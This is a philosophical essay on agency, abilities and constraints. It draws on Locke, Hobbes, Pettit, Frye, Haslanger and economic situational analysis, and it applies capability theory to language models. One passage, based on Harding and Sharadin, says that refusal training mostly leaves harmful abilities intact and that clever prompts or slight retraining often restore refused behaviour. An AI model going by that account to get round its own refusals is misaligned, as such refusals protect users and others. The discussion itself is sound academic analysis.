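# How circumstances limit what an agent can do, and whether a constrained agent is less of an agent

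## Agency, options and constraints: what the terms mean

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act for goals or reasons, or the use of that capacity. An agent is a being with that capacity. How much an agent can do at a given moment also depends on things outside it, such as doors, money, laws, tools and other people. When these leave an agent very few options, some philosophers hold that it has less agency, while others hold that it has as much as before but fewer chances to use it.

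John Locke, in the chapter "Of Power" of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he longs to see and talk to. When he wakes, he is glad of the company and stays willingly, though he could not get out if he tried. Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man's stay is voluntary, yet the man is not at liberty to leave.

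Locke concluded that willing and liberty are different. He defined liberty as an agent's power to do a thing or to hold back from it, whichever his mind prefers. If either is out of his power, he acts under necessity, even when he likes what he cannot avoid. An action can therefore be both voluntary and necessary. The man in the locked room does not notice his lack of liberty, because he does not want to leave. The lack is usually easier to notice, as in Locke's other example, where a bridge breaks under a man and he falls into the water despite wishing not to.

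### What counts as acting

Most recent philosophy of action starts from work by Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Their views differ, but together they produced what is now called the standard conception of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets it out in two claims: an event is an action only if the agent does something intentionally in it, and doing something intentionally is closely connected to doing it for a reason.

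Suppose you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. You still alerted the burglar, because doing so is the same event as turning on the light, and that event was intentional when described as turning on the light. (Some philosophers count two actions here, one of which brings about the other.) Your reason consists of a goal and a belief about how to reach it, since you want to see and think the switch will help. Anscombe and Davidson at first took acting intentionally and acting for a reason to be the same thing. Many philosophers now think that an intention is more than a desire and a belief, since people also use intentions to plan ahead and to guide what they are doing.

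The standard theory combines this conception with Davidson's claim about causes. It holds that an event is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The theory's defenders have had most trouble explaining what "in the right way" means. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens by itself. His intention caused the movement, but he did not let go of the rope on purpose.

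This account suits adult humans well but other creatures less well. A bacterium has no beliefs, so far as anyone knows, but it regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that keep it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that this is enough for "minimal agency", which requires a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that acts on its own in line with a goal. They also required that the thing maintain itself through a metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes present machines.

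Chai and Railton (2025) use a looser test in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is a low-grade agent, since it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They treat a robot vacuum cleaner the same way if it learns a map of the room and starts and stops according to the level of dust. A grain of sand does not pass this test, because nothing in it directs it toward an end, even if a current carries it along a similar path. Daniel Dennett's test is looser still, because it allows us to credit a thing with beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

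A being can have agency in the thin sense of goal-directed behaviour but lack it in the sense of acting for reasons. The difference matters most for machines, where people who disagree about agency sometimes just mean different things by the word.

### Abilities, opportunities and options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French is an ability because speaking is an action. The fragility of a glass is not an ability because a glass is not an agent, and a person's power to understand French is not one because understanding a sentence is not usually an action.

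Abilities can be specific or general. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific ability* to serve, because she has everything she needs. At home, miles from a court and without her racquet, she still has the *general ability* to serve, since she has the training and has served many times. But she lacks the *opportunity*, which is whatever the circumstances must supply before she can use her skill. A person can also have the opportunity without the ability, as when someone who never learned tennis finds a racquet on an empty court.

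On one account, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. The philosopher John Maier has suggested reversing the order of explanation, so that having a general ability means having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about the player at home, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which one is used.

An *option* is an action that an agent is able to perform in its present circumstances. A traveller on the platform with a ticket has the option of boarding the train while the doors are open. When they close, she loses that option but keeps her general ability to board trains. Options can change from minute to minute, although general abilities usually last for years.

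It is harder to say how finely to divide options, which matters to anyone who wants to count them. Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, discuss an example from Maier's book *Options and Agency*. A dart player has the option of hitting the board, but she need not have the option of hitting any particular point on it, because her aim is not that good. This fits the ordinary idea that an option is something one can sensibly deliberate about. However, Maier also holds that whatever an agent in fact does was an option for her. Her dart lands on some exact point, so hitting that point was an option, although she could never have chosen it. Kikkert and Vetter think that these two commitments are in tension, and they seem right. It is safer to count as options only what the agent can bring about with some control. Rolling a six with a fair die is then something a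 player might do, but her option is to roll the die.

The man in Locke's room can talk, keep silent, sit down or walk about. But he cannot leave, so when it comes to going or staying, staying is his only option.

### Constraints, dispositions and autonomy

A *constraint* is a feature of the circumstances that removes an option, makes it harder or more expensive to take, or hides it. When a railway company closes a line, a commuter loses the option of taking the train to work. If the company doubles the fare instead, she can still take the train but has to pay more. If it replaces the train with a bus without telling anyone, she could still get to work by bus but does not know it.

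Older definitions are narrower. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion, so even water held in by its banks lacks it. When the obstacle is internal, as with a stone that lies still or a man "fastened to his bed by sickness", Hobbes thought the thing lacks power rather than liberty. He also thought that people can act freely out of fear. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so willingly and could refuse, and a debtor who pays for fear of prison is also free. By the wider definition, both men act under constraint, because keeping the goods or the money has become dangerous. The two definitions are compatible, since an agent can act freely in Hobbes's sense even when circumstances have made the alternative dangerous.

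Locke drew these distinctions differently. He treated palsy and the stocks alike, since both stop a man from moving his legs as he chooses, and he said that both take away freedom. He also reserved the word "restraint" for cases in which something hinders an action against the agent's will. Read literally, this means that the contented man in the locked room is under no restraint, because the lock hinders nothing he is trying to do. A constraint in the wider sense does not depend on what the agent wants, so the lock constrains the man by removing the option of leaving, even if he never tries to leave.

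A thing's *disposition* is what it would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. An agent's disposition is what it would do if it had the chance, whether or not the chance comes. A cashier who would take money from an unwatched till has that disposition even when the owner is standing beside her. An honest cashier has the same ability to take the money but no disposition to do it.

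*Autonomy* has two senses that are easily confused. In moral philosophy it means self-government, or acting from motives that are one's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires move them. A smoker who wants to be rid of his craving but lights a cigarette anyway is moved by a desire he would rather not act on, while a smoker who decides to stop, and does, governs herself. Michael Bratman has since explained self-government by a person's standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

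Engineers use "autonomy" to mean something other than self-government. In Chai and Railton's list of the capacities that make up agency, autonomy is the power to use the others more or less "without external control or intervention". A robot vacuum that cleans the flat while its owner is at work has a good deal of this *operational autonomy*, though it has no motives of its own. A clerk who needs a signature for every payment has little operational autonomy at work but may have a great deal of self-government.

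### Three cases

A prisoner in a cell has the general ability to walk, drive a car and run a business, but she lacks the opportunity because the walls and guards prevent her from using it. In Hobbes's terms, she has kept her power but lost her liberty. She still has options, such as reading, writing letters, talking to the guards and refusing food.

A hospital patient who is fully conscious but completely paralysed cannot speak or signal. Unlike the prisoner, he has also lost general abilities such as walking, because no change of room or equipment would let him walk in his present condition. Locke held that a paralytic's sitting still is "truly voluntary" so long as he prefers it to moving. The patient can also remember, work through a problem and make decisions, but it is hard to say whether these are actions. If deciding to forgive his brother were an intentional action in the standard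 sense, it seems that he would have to intend to decide to forgive him before he had decided. Alfred Mele answers that the patient intends only to settle whether to forgive him, and that this is enough to make the deciding something he does. If Mele is right, the patient still acts when he makes a decision, even though an observer could not see it.

It is also unclear whether paralysis counts as a constraint. Someone who thinks of the agent as the whole living body will say the illness has damaged the agent, but someone who thinks of it as whatever thinks and decides may say the body has become part of the agent's circumstances, as the cell is for the prisoner.

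The remaining case is an AI model, a trained program that takes in text and produces more of it. Its operators first run it as a chat system, where it can only answer the person typing to it. Then they connect the same model to a web browser, an email account and a means of payment. Chai and Railton describe an assistant of this second kind that, when asked for a cinema ticket, looks up the showings and reviews, considers what the user likes and buys the ticket. They contrast it with early versions of ChatGPT, which "only react to prompts".

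Their comparison is between different systems, so it cannot show how much of the change comes from the surroundings. Here the trained model stays the same and its operators give it tools, roughly as a friend might bring the tennis player her racquet. The parallel is imperfect because the software that connects a model to its tools often also gives it a memory or calls it repeatedly until a task is finished, which arguably changes the agent as well as its circumstances.

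### Three questions

The cases differ in what is missing. To compare them, one must first ask which abilities an agent's circumstances leave usable, what the agent has to give up to use them, and what effect using them has.

Whether an agent with fewer options has less agency depends on what agency includes. One view, which can be called the *reach view*, is that agency includes the power to affect what happens, so an agent that loses options loses some of its agency, even if its mind works as well as before. On the *capacity view*, agency lies in how an agent forms its aims and guides its actions. Losing options leaves that capacity intact but gives the agent fewer ways to use it.

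The last question is whether less agency means less risk. The prison governor can see how the prisoner behaves in her cell, and the operators can see what their model writes in a chat window. They may also need to know what the prisoner is disposed to do if released and what the model is disposed to do if given a bank account.

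## How circumstances decide which abilities can be used

A pianist at a party has the general ability to play, but she has the option only if several other conditions hold. Her hands must be working that evening. The house must have a piano with its lid unlocked, and she must know about it if it is in another room. She must also be able to bring herself to play in front of people.

### What "can" means

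The best-known account of ability is the conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

On one analysis, an agent can do whatever she would do if she tried. Circumstances matter because they help determine the result of trying. A pianist can play when the piano's lid is open but not when it is locked, because then she would fail if she tried. In 1748, David Hume similarly described liberty as a power to act or not act as we will, which belongs to everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains".

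The conditional analysis can imply that people have abilities they seem to lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a counterexample that Keith Lehrer published in 1968, in which someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so the analysis implies that he can. But he cannot choose to, so it seems that he cannot take one. The analysis can also imply that people lack abilities they have. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did not succeed when she tried, though she surely had the ability to make it.

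The golfer is the easier case, because one can say that she lacked the specific ability at that moment but kept the general one. Romy Jaster's account (2020) leads to a similar result. On this account, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A golfer who would sink 95 out of 100 such putts therefore has the ability, even if she missed this one.

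Lehrer's case is harder, and it has prompted several repairs. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that S can do A if there is some action practically available to S such that S would do A if she tried to do that action. Reaching for the red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man. The proposal gives the right answer, but it does not explain what makes an action available, which is close to what we wanted to know.

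Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara instead explained abilities as dispositions. Simple conditionals fail for the dispositions of ordinary objects too. A crystal glass stuffed with packing foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone struck it. Philosophers say that the foam *masks* the fragility. Fara proposes that S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in C, she tries to. If abilities are dispositions of this kind, they can be masked too, and the locked lid stops the pianist from playing without taking away her ability to play.

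Randolph Clarke objected that this leaves out what is up to the agent. If a lock would stop the pianist and she has no control over the lock, then whether she plays is not up to her, however skilled she is. The dispositionalists can answer that they are describing her general ability, while Clarke is describing her options. That seems right, and their account explains why she is still a pianist when the lid is locked, but it does not explain what she can do at the party. Fara thought the account handles the case of the red sweets, but Clarke doubted it.

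### Which facts to hold fixed

Vihvelin also distinguishes *narrow* from *wide* abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend on her physical makeup, so an exact physical copy of her, under the same laws of nature, would have the same ones anywhere. Her wide abilities also depend on her surroundings. If one copy of the pianist is in a concert hall and another is on a raft, both have the narrow ability to play, but only the first has the wide ability. This distinction is similar to the one between general and specific ability, but not identical. A pianist under anaesthetic temporarily loses the narrow ability to play because the drug has changed her body, but most people would say she still has the general ability.

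A narrow ability may depend on circumstances more than this suggests. *Abilities to do otherwise*, a paper that criticises Vihvelin's account of free will, argues that one cannot define an ability without mentioning a set of circumstances in which to expect success. "She can swim" usually means that she can swim in calm water and without a heavy coat. Simon Kittle has suggested that abilities differ in how wide a range of circumstances they cover. If a tennis player can serve only on a good court with no wind, her general ability is a *local* one. Even a light wind takes away her option to serve, which a better player would keep.

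The linguist Angelika Kratzer, developing an idea of David Lewis's, explained that to say someone "can" do something is to say that it is possible given certain facts, and that which facts count depends on the conversation. Suppose a thief has taken a woman's bicycle. She can ride a bicycle, given only her legs, balance and training, but she cannot ride to work this morning, given the theft as well. Two people who disagree about whether she "can cycle" may therefore agree on every fact about her. In these terms, a general ability is what is possible given a few facts about the agent, and an option is what is possible given nearly all the facts about her and her surroundings.

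Possibility alone is not enough for ability, though. Anthony Kenny pointed out in 1975 that he could pick a card that was either red or black from a pack on request, but could not pick a red one on request, or a black one. He might pick a red card, since half of them are red, but he can't control which colour he gets. Later versions of the theory therefore require the agent to succeed across a range of similar situations, which rules out a lucky draw.

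Parkinson's disease shows that circumstances can change a person's inner powers as well as permit or block their use. Timpe, in *Agency and Disability*, describes patients who can hardly start a movement by themselves but do much better when another person tells them to move. A fire alarm or a gunshot can enable such a patient to move almost normally for about a minute. Nobody knows exactly how, but the neurologists whom Timpe quotes infer that the basic pathways for voluntary action are intact and that the disease blocks their normal use. The obstacle is in the patient's brain, and a change in the surroundings briefly removes it. Timpe concludes that what a person with Parkinson's can do depends on the environment as well as the illness, and he thinks the same is true of other physical disabilities.

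### How constraints work

In notes published after his death, Lewis suggested that a person can do A when some basic action, such as moving a finger, would amount to doing A and there is no obstacle to that action. He only began to explain what counts as an obstacle.

Physical barriers are the simplest kind of constraint. A wall stops an agent from walking through that spot, whatever the agent believes. But a barrier usually blocks only one way of doing something. Someone who finds the front door locked may still be able to leave the house through the back door or a window.

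*Agency and Inner Freedom* (Garnett 2017) analyses "partial" constraint in a way that makes prices and penalties more like walls than they seem, given that the agent can still act if she pays or accepts the penalty. Mud wholly prevents a walker from taking a brisk step but does not prevent a slow, laborious one at all. We call her partly constrained because "taking a step" covers both. Similarly, after a fare increase, a commuter can no longer buy a ticket at the old fare, so she cannot both ride and keep the difference. If she can't afford the new fare, she has lost the option of taking the train altogether.

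This way of counting is accurate, but it can hide how much a loss matters. A ten-pence price rise and a prison sentence each remove one combination of act and consequence, but they differ in the value of the options they leave. A list of options should therefore also record what the agent would give up by choosing each one.

A threat is a penalty that another person attaches to an option to steer the agent away from it. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to hand over the money and, as Hobbes would insist, able to refuse, but he removes the option of keeping both. A threat also depends on what the victim believes. If the robber's gun is a toy and he would run away if challenged, the victim could safely refuse, but hands over the money because they don't know this. A bluff leaves the victim's options and their consequences unchanged, but misleads the victim about what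 would happen if they refused.

Missing information can also remove an option entirely. Garnett imagines a prisoner who can reach the combination lock on his cell door but does not know the numbers. In one sense the way out is open, because his fingers could easily enter the right sequence. But like Kenny with the cards, he cannot produce the right one on request. If an option is something that an agent can bring about with some control, the prisoner does not have the option of leaving. The commuter who has not heard about the replacement bus does have the option of taking it, because she would only have to think of it. Ignorance therefore removes an option only when the agent could not do the thing even if she thought of trying. Otherwise it just hides the option.

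The remaining kind is harder to classify. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with her, because somebody could do so at will. His central example is a slave with a kindly master who lets him go where he likes. By the conditional analysis, the slave can go to town, since he would get there if he tried. But he needs the master's permission, which the master could withdraw. Pettit calls this *domination* and thinks it exists even if the master never uses his power to interfere.

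A master's power to interfere may not in itself remove any of the slave's options. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have replied that an ordinary account of freedom can already include this power, since a master who might interfere makes the slave less likely to be able to carry out his plans. One can also say that the slave has the option of going to town while the master approves, but not the option of going regardless of the master's approval. If he has to flatter the master to keep him in a good mood, that is a further burden on going. These points cover most of what Pettit has in mind, but not the case of a master who is certain never to interfere. In that case, Pettit's complaint seems to be more about the relation between the two men than about what the slave can do.

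### Why constraints have to be assessed together

Examining constraints one at a time can mislead. Marilyn Frye illustrates this with a birdcage in *Oppression*, an essay from her 1983 book *The Politics of Reality*. Someone who looks closely at a single wire cannot see why the bird doesn't fly around it, and inspecting every other wire in turn would not help. Only someone who steps back can see that the wires together are as confining as the walls of a dungeon.

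Most things can be done in more than one way. If a town has three routes out, a traveller can still leave when any one of them is closed, but not when all three are. Each closure looks harmless if we consider it alone, but decisive if we consider reopening that route while the other two stay closed. Even this second test can fail. Removing one thin wire from a birdcage may leave a gap too narrow for the bird, so neither test shows that any single wire matters, even though the wires together confine the bird.

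Frye was writing about the position of women, and her claim was stronger than this. She held that the barriers women face are "systematically related" rather than accidental, so that avoiding one exposes a woman to another, as in what she called double binds. Her best-known example is a man holding a door open for a woman. Taken alone, the gesture removes a barrier. Frye thought it belongs to a pattern in which men offer help that women do not need and withhold help that they do need, and that it implies women are incapable. One can dispute her reading of the gesture and still accept the point about cages. Whether the barriers are related matters for explaining why they are there and whether they are likely to last, but it does not change what an agent can do. Three landslides on the same night would trap the traveller as firmly as three roadblocks.

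### Rules that create options

A society's rules can create options as well as limit them. Without the rules of chess, a person could push pieces around a board, but she could not castle or give checkmate, because the rules define both. John Searle called rules of this kind *constitutive* and contrasted them with rules, such as speed limits, that regulate something people could do anyway.

Many abilities exist only because of legal rules. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1961 that the law on wills, marriages and contracts differs from the law against theft because it lets people change their legal position in ways they otherwise couldn't. Breaking the rules on witnesses makes a will invalid, but it is not a crime. Language depends on shared rules too, and without them a speaker could make noises but could not promise, apologise or ask the way.

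A rule often takes away one option and creates another. A contract makes it expensive for a builder to take a deposit and disappear, so strangers are willing to pay him one, and he gets work he could not otherwise have had. Chess players give up moving the bishop however they like, and the game would be pointless if they didn't. The number of rules an agent must follow is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent can do.

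### Is an addiction part of the agent?

In Lehrer's example, the man's own aversion stops him, rather than a wall or a lock. Garnett's example is Jane, an alcoholic who wants to stay sober but always ends up following her urge to drink. Garnett says she is a philosopher's simplification, not a portrait of real addicts. We naturally say that Jane's alcoholism prevents her from holding down a job, which makes her alcoholism sound like a constraint, though it is also a fact about what she wants.

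Ordinary wants cannot be constraints. If they were, everyone would always have exactly one option, which is whatever they most wanted to do. When someone sits reading in a room with an open door, his enjoyment of the book does not prevent him from leaving. Jane's addictive urge must therefore differ in some way from the reader's enjoyment. Alan Wertheimer, whom Garnett quotes, answers that constraints are "always conceptually external, even if they operate within the person". He thinks that when we call Jane's addiction a constraint, we have in mind a purified Jane, of whom the addiction is not a part.

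Garnett thinks this answer defeats itself. "Jane" means either the whole person with all her desires or the truer Jane who wants to be sober. If she is the whole person, the urge is one of her own desires, but it constrains her no more than the book constrains the reader. If she is the truer Jane, the urge does constrain her, but it is not one of her own motives. People who say that Jane's alcoholism holds her back mean that the same Jane has the urge and is constrained by it, which is true on neither reading. Garnett argues that their claim seems true only because we switch from one meaning of "Jane" to the other halfway through it.

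Someone might object that desires belong to a person by degrees, so Jane's urge might be only 20 per cent her own. Garnett replies, using the mud example, that "partial constraint" is a loose way of talking about specific acts, each of which a person is either prevented from doing or not. To say that Jane's urge prevents any of these acts, we would have to decide how foreign a desire must be to count as an obstacle, which brings back the problem of the two Janes.

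His argument leaves two options. We can give up the idea that constraints are external and look for some other feature that makes a desire constraining, such as abnormal strength or a failure to respond to reasons. Or we can keep the idea, as Hobbes did, and accept that freedom from obstacles concerns only what lies outside the agent. Jane's problem would then be something else, such as a failure to govern herself. But that also requires the urge to be part of her, just as a city fails to govern itself when it cannot control its own fishermen, but merely lacks power over others when the fishermen are foreign.

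Garnett makes a good case that the urge cannot be both foreign to Jane and her own, but he does not address the harder problem of which desires constrain. We may be able to decide what options she has without settling where her character ends and her circumstances begin. If Lehrer's man really cannot bring himself to reach for the sweet, he lacks the option, whether his aversion counts as part of his character or his circumstances. The boundary matters more when we ask what would restore the option, since moving the bowl closer will not help him but treatment might.

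### What a language model can do

The boundary is easier to draw for AI models, because engineers know which parts they have put together. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained core, a function that takes in text and scores every possible next word or piece of a word. They count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the request (the *prompt*), the method for picking words from the scores, any filter on the output, and any software that acts on it. They admit that this is largely a convention. If the added software becomes elaborate enough, they think it is better to call the result a new model.

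They then adapt the conditional analysis. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. They put "tries" in quotation marks because they do not want to assume that a model has a will. A model counts as trying to do X when its output is best explained as directed at X. To test this, they propose checking that the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't.

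Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when she replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when she replaces "+" with "plus". If she had first told it to output 57 whatever she asked, it would still answer 57 after the numbers changed. If she had told it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, its answer could change when only the wording did. In either case, a first answer of 57 would not be evidence that the model can add. A model can also pass both checks and still get the sum wrong, in which case it tried to add and failed.

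The test catches mistakes about what models can do. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence followed from the other when they shared enough words, and it did much worse on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail. The test may not work for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters and there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone may not settle what best explains an output, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

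A model can fail a test because it lacks the general ability or because it lacks the opportunity to use it. Prompts that ask a model to reason in steps, or show it worked examples first, often raise its score without changing the model. Harding and Sharadin think these help for different reasons. The examples get the model to try the right task, while reasoning in steps makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. A model that failed without such help may therefore have had the general ability all along, like the pianist with the locked piano. For the same reason, they think giving every model an identical prompt can make a comparison unfair, since a wording that suits one may hinder another.

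*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives more mundane reasons for caution. A model may fail a single question because the wording was ambiguous, its output varies from one run to the next, or the scoring program misread its answer. The paper therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions and treats one failure as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

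Filters and training can both stop a model from producing harmful output, but Harding and Sharadin think they work differently. If a perfect filter blocked all hate speech before the user saw it, they say, the model would keep its general ability to produce hate speech but lack the ability in that setting, because the filter masks it. Developers also use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse such requests. This changes the model itself, but Harding and Sharadin think it mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try. Their evidence is that clever prompts or a little further training often bring the behaviour back.

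If training ensured that no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech, the case would be like Lehrer's red sweets. It might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, even though it could never try. Harding and Sharadin say they could use the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues and ask which actions are practically available to the model. For a program that produces text, they suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. Availability then comes in degrees, and an action that no string of text could carry out is not available at all.

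Their definition also makes it harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. One set of conditions in which the model tries and reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability. To rule the ability out, a tester would have to know that no such conditions exist, and she can only try some of them. She must also exclude prompts that give the answer away, or almost any model would pass. If the model fails with twenty fair prompts, she has good evidence about those twenty but weaker evidence about what someone else might get it to do.

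## When the situation explains an action better than the agent's mind does

When circumstances leave someone only one option she can accept, we can often predict what she will do while knowing almost nothing about her. If a theatre with a single door catches fire, the audience will leave through that door, whether they are shy or bold. Some philosophers and economists have built theories on cases like this, in which people can seem hardly to act at all.

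### Popper, Latsis and the single exit

Karl Popper thought social scientists should explain actions by *situational analysis*. They should describe the problem a person faces, including what she wants, what she knows and what stands in her way, instead of studying her character. In one of his examples, a pedestrian called Richard is crossing a busy road to catch a train. We can understand why he stops and swerves from the positions of the cars and his aim of getting across, without asking about his childhood or opinions. As *Rule following expertise and rationality* (2019) explains, Popper held that knowing the situation largely makes up for not knowing the psychology, and that the psychology we still need may be "trivial".

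We still need to assume that people do what suits their situation as they see it. Popper admitted that this is not always true, and gave the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. He kept the assumption anyway because he thought that when a prediction fails, we usually learn more by asking whether we have misdescribed the situation than by dropping the assumption.

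In *Situational determinism in economics* (1972), Spiro Latsis criticised economists' use of this method. He called a situation *single-exit* if only one course is open to anyone who wants to survive in it. His main example was a seller under perfect competition, where many firms sell the same product and none is big enough to influence the price.

Suppose a mill grinds 1,000 tonnes of flour a month and sells it at the market price of £500 a tonne. Grain, power and wages cost £380 a tonne, and rent and loan payments come to £80,000 a month whether the mill runs or not, so the owner makes £40,000 a month. Then rivals bring the market price down to £470. If she keeps asking £500, bakers will buy the same flour elsewhere and she will lose £80,000 a month until her money runs out. If she matches the new price, she still makes £10,000 a month. We can predict that she will match it without knowing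 whether she is greedy, wants to keep her staff in work or promised her father never to sell the mill.

We can also predict what she would do at other prices. At £420 she would lose £40,000 a month by running the mill but £80,000 by leaving it idle, so she would carry on until she could get out of the lease and the loan. At £370 every tonne would add £10 to her losses, so she would stop.

Even in this example, she has more than one option. When the price falls to £470, she could close the mill at once, or keep the old price and live off her savings for a while. "Single exit" means only that one option lets the mill survive. The prediction assumes that she wants it to survive and knows the market price. These are facts about her mind, but they are true of nearly everyone who runs a mill.

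A village bakery with loyal customers is in a different position. When a supermarket opens nearby, the baker can lower his prices, bake something the supermarket doesn't sell, deliver to cafés or accept a smaller income. To predict which he will choose, we would need to know more about him. Latsis complained that economists kept explaining firms like this one as if they had a single exit, and gained no new predictions by it. He wanted them to study how firms actually make decisions. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, thinks the distinction shows well how much economists want fully deterministic models. But he agrees with critics that Latsis's case for the alternative conflicts with the theory of scientific progress Latsis was applying.

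### Why rational-choice theory does best when there is little choice

Rational-choice theory predicts that people will do whatever best serves their preferences, given their beliefs. It has well-known faults as a description of how people think. Herbert Simon pointed out that people facing a complicated choice usually settle for something good enough, because looking for the best option would take too long. Psychologists have also found people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so none of the three is best for them.

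Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argued in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) that rational choice theory can succeed because its best predictions do not depend on what happens in people's heads. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, quotes their claim that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity". They contrast firms with consumers. A firm that sets the wrong price loses money and may have to close, so we can work out its aims from its position in the market. A shopper who buys the wrong jam hardly suffers, and the theory is much less able to predict which jam she will buy. Similarly, political parties are easier to predict than individual voters.

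Poverty can narrow people's choices as much as competition does. Satz and Ferejohn cite James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 80 sacks of rice a year. One variety yields 90 sacks every year. Another yields 150 in a good year and 50 in a bad one, which averages 100 if good and bad years are equally common. A rich farmer may do well to plant the riskier variety, but the family might not survive the first bad year, so it will plant the safe one. We can explain that choice without supposing the family's members are timid by nature.

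Satz and Ferejohn compare competition with natural selection. Biologists can often predict how an animal will behave by assuming that it maximises its reproductive success, even if the animal has no such aim. Similarly, if firms that charge the wrong price close, the remaining firms will charge roughly the right one, whether their owners calculated it, copied a neighbour or were lucky. Satz and Ferejohn claim only that the firms behave as if they maximised profit, and that many states of mind could lead to the same behaviour. They do not deny that owners have beliefs and desires.

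In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested an extreme version of this idea by simulating a market in which computer programs made random bids and offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Much of the order we might have credited to clever traders therefore came from the rules of the market. However, individual bids were unpredictable, so the experiment supports predictions about the market as a whole rather than about each trader.

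Building on Satz and Ferejohn's argument, the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that when a firm faces strong outside pressure from competition, its members are "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine". Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca (2019), in *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions*, think Clark exaggerated the difference between firms and consumers. Consumers have limited budgets, and firms have more freedom than he allowed, since a firm may change its price just to see how its rivals react. Both points seem right, but a difference of degree remains. A firm with a famous brand can experiment with its prices, but the mill owner has little room to do so because bakers don't care whose flour they buy.

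### One A in the class

Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) contains a simpler example. A teacher announces that a class of 50 students will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A because her exam is the best in the class. Its originality and thoughtfulness do not fully explain her grade, because if ten students had written original and thoughtful exams, nine would still have missed the A.

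Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, uses this example to illustrate *structural explanation*, which explains what a thing does by its place in a larger whole whose parts limit one another. Garfinkel thought that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The teacher's rule changes which alternatives are possible. If the teacher had graded each exam separately, the class could have received any of 3⁵⁰ sets of grades, or about 7 × 10²³. Under the rule, any of the 50 students can get the A, and there are about 6 × 10¹³ ways to choose which 24 of the others get Bs. That leaves only about 3 × 10¹⁵ sets, each with exactly one A.

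The rule therefore explains why exactly one student gets an A, and we would learn nothing more about that by studying the students. To explain why Mary gets it rather than Bob, we have to compare their work.

Haslanger then discusses Lisa and Larry, a couple she takes from work by Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd. They are equally talented and educated, and neither thinks childcare is a woman's job. They have a baby and can't afford good childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75 per cent of what men earn, so the family can expect to lose less income if Lisa stops working, and she does. Employers come to expect that women will leave, so they offer them worse jobs, which helps keep the wage gap in place for the next couple.

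The wage gap explains why Lisa quit and Larry didn't. She quit because she wanted what was best for her family, but he may have wanted that just as much, so her wish does not explain the difference. The wage gap would also explain why another woman in Lisa's position made the same choice, even if she had a very different personality.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe a common worry about such explanations, which is that it is unclear how a social structure could affect people except through their thoughts. Haslanger replies that a structure also limits what they can choose from. She cannot make idli, a kind of steamed cake, if nobody around her sells the steamer, and changing her attitude would not help. She also uses Fred Dretske's example of Clyde, who stands up when the Queen enters. The Queen's entrance explains why he stood at that moment, while the etiquette for her subjects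 explains why he stood rather than clapped. Clyde's mind is still involved, because he has to know the etiquette, but the etiquette explains why so many other people would do the same.

Haslanger says Lisa's decision can still be rational and autonomous. She also says quitting was Lisa's "only real option" as a wife and mother in that system, although as an individual Lisa could have left Larry and the baby. If an option is anything Lisa was able to do, she had several, but the others would have meant giving up more than she was willing to lose.

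### Is a predictable agent less of an agent?

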